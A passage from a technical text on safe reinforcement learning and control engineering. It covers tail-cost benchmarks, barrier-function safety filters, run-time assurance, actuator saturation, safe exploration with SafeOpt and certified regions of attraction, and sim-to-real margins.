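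*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) measures the worst episodes by conditional value at risk, the average cost of the 10% of episodes with the highest costs. It tested five standard algorithms on a navigation task with hazards and a cost budget of 25. Three earned a reward of about 25, but their average costs were around 50, and their worst 10% of episodes averaged 110 to 134. Only CPO kept its average cost within the budget, at 19, but its worst 10% still averaged 139, and its reward was only 2.9.

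Simulated driving gives similar results. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, report how often single episodes exceeded the budget under PPO-Lagrangian. This happened in 18% of episodes on the easiest roads, 33% on the middle ones and 39% on the hardest. Most of these episodes exceeded four times the budget, making up 14%, 26% and 32% of all episodes. On the middle and hardest roads that is more than a quarter of episodes, so the average must have exceeded the budget too. PPO-Lagrangian aims to keep the average within the budget, but with neural networks it doesn't guarantee even that.

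The *CRAX* benchmark covers more methods. Tomilin and colleagues trained each on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten random starting points, and counted a policy as safe if its average cost was below 25. The table gives the share of tasks in which each method was safe and how many times out of 24 it earned the highest reward of any safe method.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Highest safe reward |
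|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (ignores cost) | 25% | 12% | 0% | 2 |
| PPO with cost subtracted from reward | 88% | 38% | 25% | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 88% | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| P3O (penalty grows after violations) | 62% | 75% | 75% | 8 |
| FOCOPS (restricts each policy update) | 75% | 88% | 88% | 6 |

PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the average budget more often than any other method but rarely earned the highest reward. P3O earned the highest reward but broke the budget in about three tasks out of ten. It also had the largest overshoot during training on nearly every task. On one of these tasks, its cost during training averaged more than double the budget, although the final policy met the budget. A table of final results would not show these violations, which would have caused damage on a real machine.

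### Tightening the budget

The simplest way to reduce violations is to train with a smaller budget than the real one. Tomilin and colleagues found that lowering PPO-Lagrangian's training budget from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than raising it to 35 increased it. For the best possible policies, the loss is always at least as large as the gain, because an operator could toss a coin before each episode to choose between the best policy for 15 and the best policy for 35. The average cost would be at most 25, so the best policy for 25 must earn at least the average of their rewards.

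A designer can also choose the cost so that a limit on its average also limits the probability of any violation. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts the unsafe steps in an episode and requires their average number to be at most $\delta$. The probability of one or more unsafe steps can't be larger than their average number, so it is also at most $\delta$. But unsafe steps often come in groups, which makes the limit stricter than necessary. If a robot that enters a hazard stays there for 50 steps, a limit of $\delta=0.05$ allows it to enter a hazard in only one episode in 1,000, although one in 20 would have been acceptable.

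Tightening a constraint reduces reward more on some tasks than on others. Tetteh and Fleming tried four stricter kinds of constraint on their navigation tasks, including one that penalised the predicted worst outcomes of each action. As the constraints became stricter, reward fell towards zero, yet the worst tenth of episodes still had costs above about 130. The same general approach worked in their locomotion tasks, where a simulated robot has to run below a speed limit. On one of these tasks, the policies earned a reward of 2,868 with no violations in any evaluation episode. On another, the strictest method and the counterpart of PPO-Lagrangian for a different training algorithm both kept their worst episodes within the budget, but the strictest method earned about 9% less reward.

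Their explanation is that a running robot can be both safe and successful in almost every episode, whereas safe navigation episodes were rare or earned little reward. They tested this by varying the number of hazards in one task, and the results supported it. As the number rose from one to sixteen, the cost in the worst tenth of episodes rose from 41 to 397, and reward fell from about 27 to 7. But they trained only one policy for each number of hazards, and the cost didn't rise steadily between those two points.

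A policy can also have low cost because it has stopped doing its task. In the driving study, adding an image-based reward reduced the share of very costly episodes on the hardest roads from 32% to 19%. But the share of episodes with no cost and very little reward rose from 5% to 29%, so some of the improvement may have come from cars that hardly drove.

*SB-TRPO* (2025) argues for a violation budget of zero where a violation means a damaged robot or a car accident, because any positive budget permits some violations and the designer has to choose its size arbitrarily. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) reports that a legged robot broke no hard constraints in 5,000 simulated episodes, although it broke some softer ones, one of them 12% to 15% of the time depending on the terrain. During training, the robot received no further reward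 in an episode once it broke a hard constraint. The 5,000 episodes show, with 95% confidence, only that hard violations occur in fewer than about one in 1,700 episodes, and only under the simulator's conditions.

### Safety filters

A safety filter checks each action that a policy proposes and changes it if it would lead out of a safe set. One common design uses a control barrier function, a quantity $h$ that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For a robot near a wall, $h$ can be the distance to the wall in metres. The filter allows an action only if

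$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge -a\,h,$$

where the designer chooses the positive number $a$. With $a=2$ per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second from a metre away, but at no more than 0.2 metres per second from 10 centimetres. If it always moves as fast as the filter allows, the distance shrinks in proportion to $e^{-2t}$ and never reaches zero.

When the proposed action breaks this condition, the filter replaces it with the nearest action that satisfies it. *LEAP-CBF* (2026) explains that for many machines the condition is linear in the action, so finding the nearest permitted action is a quadratic program that a computer can solve quickly at every control step.

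The filter needs a model to predict $dh/dt$. If the prediction can be wrong by up to $e$, the filter only ensures that

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge -a\,h-e=-a\left(h+\frac{e}{a}\right).$$

This keeps $h$ above $-e/a$, but not necessarily above zero. With $a=2$ and an error of 0.1 metres per second, the robot can end up 5 centimetres past the boundary. Requiring the predicted rate to be at least $-ah+e$ removes the violation. The added $e$ is also a back-off, because the filter stops the robot 5 centimetres short of the boundary when the model is exact.

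A larger $a$ reduces the possible violation but requires harder braking. A robot approaching at speed $v$ along the filter's limit has to decelerate at $av$. At 2 metres per second, that is 4 metres per second squared with $a=2$ and 8 with $a=4$. If the motors can't brake that hard, no permitted action satisfies the condition.

The one-equation plant from earlier sections has the same difficulty. If its deviation must stay below 0.8, the filter needs an inward push of 0.8 at that limit, and the actuator can deliver 1. A disturbance of up to 0.3 raises the required push to 1.1, which is more than the actuator can deliver. A barrier function therefore protects a plant only if its safe set lies within the recoverable set for the disturbances the plant will encounter.

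*Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (Fikri, 2026) derives an exact test of whether a permitted action exists and calculates how much control action is left over. In a simulated stress test with 16 combinations of model errors, the filter kept the plant safe every time. The largest torque was 1.173 of the available 1.18 newton-metres, which left less than 1% in reserve. An operator who saw only that the plant stayed within its limits wouldn't know how close the filter had come to failing.

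Sensor errors need a separate allowance. If a sensor overestimates the robot's distance from the wall by 3 centimetres, the filter can let the robot go 3 centimetres past the boundary, whatever the value of $a$. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025) point out in *Safety Under State Uncertainty* that a barrier function strictly requires exact knowledge of the state, and they add a correction term to make the filter robust to such errors.

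### Switching to a backup controller

A monitor can hand control to a backup controller instead of correcting individual actions. The backup is usually simpler and performs less well, but engineers have verified the set of states from which it recovers. Aerospace engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance.

The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still recover, which is before the learned controller visibly fails. The warning light in the Gripen came on too late for recovery. Suppose the monitor of the one-equation plant checks the state every 0.1 units of time, and a faulty policy may push outward at full strength between two checks. Without a disturbance, the recoverable set ends at a deviation of 1, but the monitor has to switch at 0.81 because from there the plant could reach that edge before the next check. With a disturbance of up to 0.1, it has to switch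 at 0.71, because the edge is nearer and the plant can move towards it faster.

A fixed threshold of this kind interrupts many harmless actions. At a deviation of 0.85, for example, a policy that is already pushing hard inward doesn't need a backup. A more permissive monitor checks whether the backup could still recover *after* the proposed action. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that simulates the proposed action followed by a series of backup actions. It permits the proposed action only if the simulation ends in a state known to be safe, such as a car at a standstill. Otherwise the backup acts at once.

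Each check depends on the accuracy of its simulation and takes time to compute. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) say in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* that existing switching rules are often too conservative and can still, in principle, allow violations. They train the switching rule with reinforcement learning so that the monitor uses the experimental controller as much as possible while keeping the plant safe.

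### Does a policy become dependent on its filter?

Engineers can add the filter after training or use it during training as well. Training with a filter prevents most accidents, but the policy may never learn to avoid danger without help. If the filter replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, the policy earns the same reward as if it had proposed the safe action. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) warns that training with run-time assurance always carries a risk that the policy will come to depend on it.

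*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) measured this dependence. A simulated drone had to follow a figure-eight path that extended 5% beyond its position limits, so tracking the path accurately would take it past them. The researchers trained some policies with a filter active and a penalty for each correction it made, and others with neither, then tested all of them with and without the filter. The maximum reward was 250.

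| Training | Reward with filter | Reward without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202 | 202 |

The policy with the highest reward, trained at a penalty weight of 1, lost 85% of that reward without the filter. A weight of 10 almost eliminated the average loss and lowered the reward earned with the filter by less than 2%. But every policy broke constraints without the filter, even those trained with the heaviest penalties. The policy trained without a filter earned more without one because it could then fly past the limits.

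With the filter in place, training with it had clear advantages. Violations during training fell from 83% of steps to about 0.2%. The control signals also became smoother because there was less chattering, in which the policy repeatedly proposes a violation and the filter blocks it. On a real drone, the best policy trained with a filter scored 316 out of 375, compared with 264 for a policy trained with neither a filter nor a penalty for violations. A policy trained with only the penalty scored 312, so most of the gain in score did not require training with a filter.

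The filter on the real drone also relied on an optimistic estimate of model error. The researchers measured errors as large as 0.127, but they treated the extreme values as outliers and designed the filter for errors up to 0.052, so its guarantee doesn't cover larger errors.

Oh and colleagues make the strongest case for training with a filter. They prove that training with a perfect filter, one that blocks exactly the actions that lead out of the largest possible safe set, doesn't lower the performance a policy can eventually reach. If the filter stays on, a policy that is optimal with it performs as well as the best policy that never breaks a constraint. The proof also assumes that the plant doesn't change and that every episode starts in a safe state.

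The experiments used a simulated car, with two tasks and five training runs for each method. With the filter that simulates backup actions, no violations occurred during training, and the final reward matched or exceeded that of ordinary training. A second filter, which used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe, allowed some violations, but fewer than training without a filter. Because the experiments were all in simulation, they didn't test how the filters handle mismatches between a model and a real machine.

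The proof doesn't contradict the drone results, because it concerns the policy and filter together and places no requirement on what the policy does alone. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) accepts this limit and always pairs each robot policy with the filter it trained with. The policy learns to avoid unnecessary overrides by the filter, since they interfere with its task.

Dependence on the filter therefore matters to the extent that the filter can fail. The filter can fail because of a wrong model, a saturated actuator or a software fault, and a dependent policy makes the first two more likely to cause harm. A policy that normally stays half a metre from the wall rarely needs the filter, so a 5-centimetre error in the filter will seldom matter. If a policy drives at the wall and relies on the filter to stop it, the same error causes a violation on nearly every approach. Penalising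 the filter's corrections restores some of the distance, and testing the policy in simulation without the filter shows how much distance it keeps on its own.

### Actuators at their limits

Training can also use up the actuators' reserve. If the reward increases steadily with the push in one direction and doesn't penalise effort, the largest possible push is always best. This produces bang-bang control, which switches between full force in one direction and full force in the other. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) notes that maximising reward in small time steps tends to produce it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers a Novel Control Algorithm for Mitigating Flow-Induced Vibrations* (2026), a policy learned to reduce the vibration of two cylinders in a flow by rotating them. Its commands were varied at first, but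 it ended up alternating both motors between roughly plus and minus their maximum.

Bang-bang control, which always applies full force, is sometimes the right choice. It returns a plant to its target in the shortest time, and near the edge of the recoverable set, less force would not be enough. Close to the target, however, it applies full force against even the smallest deviation. Suppose the controller pushes the one-equation plant with −1 for any positive deviation and +1 for any negative one, with a delay of 0.1 units of time. The plant then never settles and swings about 0.105 to either side of its target, with the actuator always at maximum. On a real machine, this wears out motors and gears. A control surface with a limited speed would also spend much of its time moving at that speed, the condition that added so much delay in the Gripen.

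Policies can saturate even if the reward doesn't favour it. Many networks pass their output through a function that flattens near the actuator's limits. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) describes how learning too quickly can push a network into the flat part of this function. Small tracking errors then cause aggressive actions and oscillation. The policy also becomes slow to correct itself, because changing the network's parameters hardly alters its output there.

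The cart-pole researchers put a low-pass filter, which removes rapid changes, between the network and the motor, and describe it as critical for protecting their laboratory equipment. The filter adds lag, which reduces phase margin, so it is better to include it during training, as they did, than to add it afterwards. Another approach is to penalise abrupt changes in the action. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (Kwak and Hwang, 2026) combines such a penalty with one that keeps actions similar in similar situations. In simulation, this gave smoother control and better performance than earlier smoothing methods, so smoothing the actions doesn't have to reduce reward.

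### Relaxing the back-off after a quiet period

A back-off that works produces no violations, which can make it look unnecessary. Suppose operators start with a back-off of 0.20 in the earlier example with a standard deviation of 0.05, and reduce it by 0.01 after every 100 steps without a violation. If they kept it at 0.20, the risk of a violation in 1,000 steps would be 3%. Under their rule, half of the machines break the limit within about 740 steps, when the back-off has fallen to 0.13. Each machine has a perfect record until its first violation, so the operators get no warning that the risk is rising. The rule is invented, but any rule that counts only violations has the same weakness.

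Some training algorithms do something similar automatically. In PPO-Lagrangian, the penalty for cost falls whenever the average cost is below the budget, so a series of safe episodes makes the policy less cautious. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) shows that the penalty falls more slowly, or rises faster, if the algorithm uses the worst episodes instead of the average. For example, if a policy with a budget of 25 has a cost of 0 in 90% of episodes and 100 in the rest, its average cost is 10 and the usual rule lowers the penalty. A rule that uses the worst tenth of episodes raises the penalty, because the cost in those episodes is 100.

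Operators can also learn more from a period without violations by recording how close the machine came to its limit. A thousand steps without a violation show, with 95% confidence, only that the violation rate is below about 0.3% per step. With the recorded distances, operators can use the same steps to estimate the standard deviation of the error to within a few per cent, and then calculate the risk of a smaller back-off before they try it. They still have to assume a shape for the distribution of rare, large errors, because a thousand steps contain too few of those to check it.

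## How exploration tests and changes behaviour near the limits

Without exploration, a machine's records may contain little information about the plant, even when the controller performs well. Exploration makes the records more informative, but it also pushes the plant towards its limits. The updates that follow can change how large a deviation the controller can recover from.

### Good control produces uninformative data

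Suppose a plant follows

$$x(t+1)=a\,x(t)+b\,u(t)+w(t),$$

where $a$ is the factor by which a deviation grows at each step without control, $b$ is the strength of the actuator and $w$ is a random disturbance. The engineer knows neither $a$ nor $b$. If the controller always pushes with $u=-0.7x$, the deviation follows $x(t+1)=(a-0.7b)\,x(t)+w(t)$. However long the machine runs, the records determine only the combination $a-0.7b$. If that is 0.5, the plant could have $a=1.2$ and $b=1$, or $a=1.9$ and $b=2$.

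These two plants produce statistically identical records but have different margins. With $a=1.2$, the loop stays stable if the controller's gain falls to 0.29 times its present value or rises to 3.1 times. With $a=1.9$, the limits are 0.64 and 2.1. For a cost of $0.56x^2+u^2$, the optimal gain is 0.7 for the plant with $a=1.2$ and 0.80 for the other. An engineer with only these records can't tell whether the controller should change.

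Lee and colleagues, whose lower bound on excess cost depends on how informative the experiments are, describe the general case for a plant whose full state the controller measures. A change in an unknown parameter may alter both the plant's own motion and its response to control. If the two effects cancel under the current policy, the Fisher information about that parameter is zero, even though the optimal controller may depend on it. A near-optimal policy can therefore run indefinitely without producing the data needed to make it optimal.

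The engineer can fix this by adding random pushes of known size, called probing noise. In the example, the plant's response to such a push depends on $b$ alone, so the engineer can estimate $b$ and then work out $a$. Lee and colleagues calculated how much information various levels of probing noise provide for a different plant with one noisy measurement. The noise level is the standard deviation of the added pushes, and the information is in units that depend on the sensor. The last column follows from their cost function, which adds at least 1 for each squared unit of push.

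| Probing noise | Information per time step | Added average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.6 | 0 |
| 1 | 20.4 | at least 1 |
| 10 | 194 | at least 100 |
| 100 | 17,600 | at least 10,000 |

The natural disturbances on this plant have a standard deviation of 1 and provide some information. Adding pushes of the same size increases that information by only 10%. Pushes ten times as large provide about ten times as much information, so the engineer needs about a tenth as many experiments. However, these larger pushes add at least 100 to an optimal average cost of 28. When the pushes are large, information and cost both grow with the square of their size. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend designing experiments to reveal the parameters that matter most for control, within the limits of the actuators.

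### How margin affects exploration noise

The same random push moves a loop much further if the loop is close to instability. Suppose the deviation follows

$$x(t+1)=r\,x(t)+e(t),$$

where $e$ is random noise and $r$ is the fraction of a deviation that remains after one step. The loop becomes unstable when $r$ reaches 1. The standard deviation of $x$ is $1/\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times that of the noise. In the last column of the table, the limit is five times the standard deviation of the noise, on either side of the target.

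| $r$ | Spread of $x$ relative to the noise | Steps for a deviation to halve | Share of steps beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1 | 0.0015% |
| 0.95 | 3.2 | 14 | 12% |
| 0.99 | 7.1 | 69 | 48% |

On the plant with $a=1.2$ and $b=1$, controller gains of 0.7, 0.25 and 0.21 give these three values of $r$. Noise that is harmless with the highest gain puts the plant beyond its limit about half the time with the lowest. In this linear model the plant always returns after a deviation, but an unstable plant with a limited actuator could not be brought back after even one excursion beyond the recoverable set.

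Short trials hide much of this effect, because large deviations take time to build up. Ten steps after starting from rest, the spread is 2.6 times the noise for $r=0.95$ and 3.0 times for $r=0.99$. An engineer who ran only ten-step trials might conclude that the two loops are almost equally safe.

An engineer can make the pushes smaller near the stability limit, but then learning takes longer. Keeping the spread they cause as small at $r=0.99$ as at $r=0.5$ requires pushes about six times smaller. Estimating the actuator's strength $b$ equally well then takes about 38 times as much data.

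An engineer can also estimate $r$ from the random motion. If the true value is 0.95, the standard error after 1,000 steps is about 0.01. The estimate shows how quickly small deviations die out with the present controller. Without probing noise, it doesn't show how much the gain could change before the loop became unstable, as the two plants with identical records demonstrate.

### Exploration changes the states, the data and the edge

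Random pushes immediately move the plant into states it would not otherwise have reached. The training program later uses data from those states to change the policy, and the new policy may recover from a different set of states.

The recoverable set depends on the plant and its actuators, not on the policy, so it stays the same during learning. The region of attraction is the set of states from which the current policy brings the plant back, so it can change with every update. For example, the recoverable set of the unstable one-equation plant ends at a deviation of 1, but its region of attraction ends at 0.6 under a policy that uses at most 60% of the available push. If an update produces such a policy and exploration later takes the plant to 0.8, the policy will not bring it back, although an earlier policy would have.

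A series of updates can also use up the stability margin while every one of them increases the reward. Suppose a controller has to hold a plant against a constant load of 1, and its measurements arrive one step late:

$$x(t+1)=x(t)-k\,x(t-1)+1+e(t).$$

Here $k$ is the controller's gain, and $e$ represents random pushes with a standard deviation of 0.1. The reward is minus the average squared deviation. A higher gain reduces the steady error, $1/k$, but the loop becomes unstable when $k$ reaches 1.

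| Gain $k$ | Average squared deviation | Rise in plant gain that causes instability | Spread caused by the pushes, relative to their size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.02 | 100% | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 2.07 | 43% | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.60 | 25% | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.31 | 11% | 2.7 |
| 0.95 | 1.25 | 5% | 3.7 |

A program that moves down this table improves its reward with each update. The last update lowers the average squared deviation by only 5% but more than halves the remaining margin. It also makes further exploration riskier, because the same random pushes now cause more than twice as much spread as they did at the start.

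The size of the exploration noise affects where the updates end. If the pushes have a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.1, large gains amplify them so much that the best gain is about 0.69, which leaves room for a 45% rise in the plant's gain. Training programs usually reduce exploration over time. In this example, that would move the best gain from 0.69 to about 0.95 and remove most of the margin. (Stronger disturbances had the opposite effect on Doyle's plant, so keeping the noise high isn't a general remedy.)

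### SafeOpt

Some algorithms choose where to explore by calculating which experiments are safe. The best known is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues developed in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015) to choose a system's settings by experiment. In control, these settings are usually a few gains. The survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains that tuning a few parameters often needs much less data than training a deep policy and may allow stronger guarantees.

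SafeOpt models the unknown relation between settings and performance with a Gaussian process. This is a statistical model that gives a predicted value $\mu$ for each setting and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for the uncertainty of the prediction. The uncertainty is small near settings that the program has tested and grows with distance. The search works as follows:

1. The engineer supplies at least one setting that is known to be safe and a threshold $h$ below which performance must not fall.
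2. The program calculates a lower bound $\mu-\beta\sigma$ and an upper bound $\mu+\beta\sigma$ for each setting, where $\beta$ determines how cautious it is.
3. It enlarges the safe set. A new setting qualifies if some setting already in the set has a lower bound $\ell$ that satisfies $\ell-Ld\ge h$. Here $d$ is the distance between the two settings, and $L$ is the steepest slope that the engineer thinks possible.
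4. It marks the safe settings that could enlarge the set, which are those where a result at the upper bound would make at least one new setting qualify. It also marks those that could be the best, because their upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound.
5. It tests the marked setting with the largest uncertainty, adds the result to the model and returns to step 2.

For example, if the performance threshold is 4, the lower bound on performance at a tested gain is 9, and performance can't change by more than 20 per unit of gain, then every gain within 0.25 of the tested one is safe.

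Sui and colleagues prove that, if the assumptions hold, the program has a high probability of never testing an unsafe setting. It also eventually finds a setting close to the best one it can reach safely, which may not be the best overall. With a single gain to tune, for example, the program can't cross an unsafe range to reach a better gain on the other side.

The method's first applications were film recommendations and electrical stimulation of the spinal cord. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) were the first to use it on a robot, in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*. They tuned two controller gains on a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small four-rotor drone that had to move one metre sideways in each five-second trial. The program could choose among 10,000 combinations of gains, and the researchers deliberately included some that were certain to crash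 the drone. The initial controller was slow but stable.

The program ran 30 experiments without testing a combination of gains below the safety threshold, and it found gains that gave a fast, smooth response. It began close to the initial gains, then moved further out to enlarge the safe set, and finally tested more finely around the best result. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have begun with the most uncertain combination, which made the drone unstable.

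In SafeOpt, the tests that enlarge the safe set usually lie on its boundary, because the model is least certain there. The method therefore repeatedly tests the edge of what it considers safe, where errors in its bounds matter most. The drone experiments used $\beta = 2$. If the model is correct, a test exactly at the limit of what this rule permits has a 2.3% chance of falling below the threshold. Thirty independent tests of this kind would have about a 50% chance of at least one violation. Most of the drone's tests were probably safer, since many were near the initial or the best gains. Still, 30 successes alone would be consistent with a failure rate of almost 10% per test.

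### Exploring within a certified region of attraction

A controller can be safe from one starting state and unsafe from another, but tuning by whole trials treats it as simply safe or unsafe. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues calculate which states are safe under the current policy and explore only among those (*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, 2017).

Their program starts with an approximate model of the plant and a policy that recovers from small deviations. A Gaussian process describes how the real plant may differ from the model. As in the verification of neural controllers, the program uses a Lyapunov function, which is an energy-like function of the state. For each state on a grid, it calculates the highest energy the plant could plausibly have one step later. The certified region contains all states below a chosen energy level, provided that at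 every grid point in the region this highest energy is lower than the present energy by enough to account for the states between grid points.

The program explores inside this region, looking for the state and action where the model is most uncertain and accepting only actions that will keep the plant inside. The current policy brings the plant to that state and takes over again whenever exploration reaches the boundary, much like the backup controller in a safety filter. After each measurement, the program updates the model and the policy, then recalculates the region. If an update shrinks the region, the program can return to the previous policy, which is still certified.

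The one-equation plant illustrates the difference between learning where the limit is and changing it. Suppose its actuator has an unknown strength between 0.8 and 1.2, with a true value of 1. A policy that uses at most 60% of the push has a true limit of 0.6, but it is certain to recover only from deviations below 0.48 (0.6 times 0.8), which is its certified limit. Using the full push raises the certified limit to 0.8 and the true limit to 1. If measurements then narrow the strength to between 0.95 and 1.05, the certified limit rises to 0.95, but the true limit stays at 1.

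Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak to lift it back from large angles. The initial model assumed too small a mass and no friction, so the policy designed for it pushed too weakly and recovered from only a small range of states. After 50 measurements, the program had trained a neural network that performed much better and had a larger certified region. This region lay within the true region of attraction, and the pendulum never fell during learning.

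The theory's formula for the width of the uncertainty bounds was too cautious for efficient learning, so the researchers simplified the experiment by setting $\beta$ to 2. With that value, the bounds hold with high probability for each state separately, but not for all states at once. The number of grid points is another obstacle. With 100 points per state variable, a pendulum needs 10,000 points, and a drone with twelve state variables would need $10^{24}$.

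### When performance falls off a cliff

Both methods assume a safe starting point and a limit on how abruptly the plant's behaviour can change. The starting point is often an existing controller that works poorly but reliably. The limit on abrupt change is much harder to justify near a stability boundary. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that safe learning is impossible without some such assumption, because even a slight change of policy can produce drastically different behaviour in a discontinuous system.

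The plant with delayed measurements shows how the assumption can fail. Suppose the engineer considers any gain safe if it keeps the average squared deviation below 2, and the program can measure this average exactly. For gains between 0.7 and 0.95, the curve is never steeper than 6 per unit of gain, so an engineer who knew only this range might choose $L=6$. Starting at a gain of 0.8, the program would certify gains up to 0.87. After a test at 0.87 it would certify gains up to 0.97, and after a test at 0.97, up to 1.09. All these tests would have been safe, but the loop is unstable at 1.09.

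The curve is still falling at a gain of 0.9, but then turns upwards so sharply that its slope is about 140 where it crosses the threshold, at a gain of 0.993. With $L=140$ the program would never certify an unsafe gain, but it would have to enlarge the safe set about 36 times to get from 0.8 to 0.95, compared with twice for $L=6$. Real measurements contain noise, so the program would have to repeat many tests, and a high $L$ could stop the safe set from growing at all.

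SafeOpt's uncertainty bounds also depend on an assumption about smoothness. Sui and colleagues calculate the width of the bounds from $B$, a limit on a mathematical norm of the performance function. This norm is a single number that is larger for functions that vary more abruptly. In their notation, the bounds lie $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ standard deviations from the prediction, where

$$\beta_t=2B+300\,\gamma_t\ln^3(t/\delta).$$

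Here $t$ is the number of experiments, $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure and $\gamma_t$ measures how much $t$ experiments can reveal. With $t=30$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\gamma_t=1$, the bounds are at least 280 standard deviations from the prediction. With bounds this wide, a program could hardly certify anything in a few dozen experiments. Later formulas give much narrower bounds, but they still require the engineer to know $B$.

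No one seems to have a practical way to obtain $B$. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) found no practically relevant example of anyone deriving a numerical value for it from realistic knowledge about a system. According to *PACSBO* (2024), guessing too high can make the search overly conservative, and guessing too low can make it unsafe. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that invalid values led to significant safety violations in numerical experiments. It concludes that engineers can't ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice as long as the algorithms rely on a value for $B$.

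Researchers have proposed two ways around this problem. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* replaces $B$ with a maximum slope and a limit on measurement noise, which engineers can interpret more easily. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that estimating the maximum slope is about as hard as estimating the norm. Its algorithm estimates the norm from data and has a proof of safety. But tests at gains up to 0.95 can't by themselves rule out an abrupt failure at 1, so any such guarantee has to assume something about untested settings.

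*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 studies that used Bayesian optimisation on real hardware, with and without safety guarantees. It reports that most practical applications of safe optimisation set $\beta$ to a constant such as 2 or 3. This often invalidates the theoretical guarantee, though it may still make the search usefully cautious. Researchers have since used the method to tune other quadrotors, a rotating drive, a Furuta pendulum and legged robots. The review also mentions a 2019 study by Wischnewski and colleagues in which wrong assumptions in the Gaussian process led to safety violations.

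Engineers can avoid some sudden failures by choosing a different measure of safety. In the plant with delayed measurements, each step multiplies the size of an oscillation by $\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the gain. This factor rises smoothly to 1 as the loop approaches instability, and its slope is below 0.6 for gains above 0.8. If the safety rule requires the factor to stay below 0.98, a program that assumes a maximum slope of 0.6 can certify gains up to 0.943 after one exact measurement at 0.8. A second measurement at 0.943 extends this to 0.958, but the program can never certify gains above 0.960, where the factor reaches 0.98. The engineer has to measure how quickly oscillations die out as well as the average performance, but the program no longer has to guess the gain at which the loop becomes unstable. This method works only when a measurable quantity predicts the failure, so it wouldn't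 reveal a limit on actuator force that small oscillations never reach.

A program can also learn from failures if they do little harm, which is more likely with a desktop pendulum than an aircraft. Stenger and colleagues distinguish safe optimisation from constrained optimisation, which requires only the final setting to be safe. Some methods allow a limited number of constraint violations. Crashes complicate the statistics because a crashed trial may produce no performance value. Recording a fixed penalty instead is simple, but it can create an artificial jump in the data that a Gaussian process models badly. Other methods predict separately whether a setting will cause a crash, or use the model to assign pessimistic values to settings that crashed.

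### Exploring in simulation

Exploring in simulation doesn't require knowing in advance which actions are safe. The program can use large random perturbations to locate the simulated plant's limits precisely, but the real plant's limits may be different.

Suppose a program tunes the gain for the plant with delayed measurements in simulation and chooses 0.95. If the real plant responds 10% more strongly than the simulated one, the real loop becomes unstable at a gain of 0.909, so 0.95 is too high. More simulated trials would only confirm that 0.95 is best for the simulated plant. A gain of 0.8 would tolerate the error, but its average squared deviation in simulation is 28% higher, so the program would not choose it unless the engineer varied the plant's gain during training or required a margin.

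An inaccurate model can also give too large a region of attraction. The model in the pendulum experiment, for example, assumed too small a mass. With a given motor, a lighter pendulum can recover from larger angles, so a region calculated from this model alone could be too large for the real pendulum. Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016), in *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems*, warn that a region estimated from a model can include states from which the real system won't recover. They propose enlarging the estimate through experiments on the real system that stay within its true region of attraction. Their demonstration was a simulation, so it tests the algorithm but not whether its assumptions hold for a real machine.

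Engineers can combine the two kinds of exploration. Stenger and colleagues suggest choosing the first setting with a model and estimating the maximum slope with simulation or a sensitivity analysis. Real experiments can then begin close to the first setting and move outwards. If the simulation shows a cliff at a gain of 1, the real plant probably has one too, though perhaps at a different gain.

Real measurements also go out of date. If an actuator wears or a drone picks up a load, a setting that passed its tests last month may no longer be safe. Stenger and colleagues describe two ways to handle this. The program can include gradual change in its statistical model, or it can delete old data. Deleting data makes the program less certain, so the safe set can shrink until new experiments enlarge it. One study in their review combined safe optimisation on a quadrotor with a test for changes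 in the drone's behaviour, so the program retuned the controller only after such a change.

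## Controllers that adapt in service: the X-15 and the failures of early adaptive control

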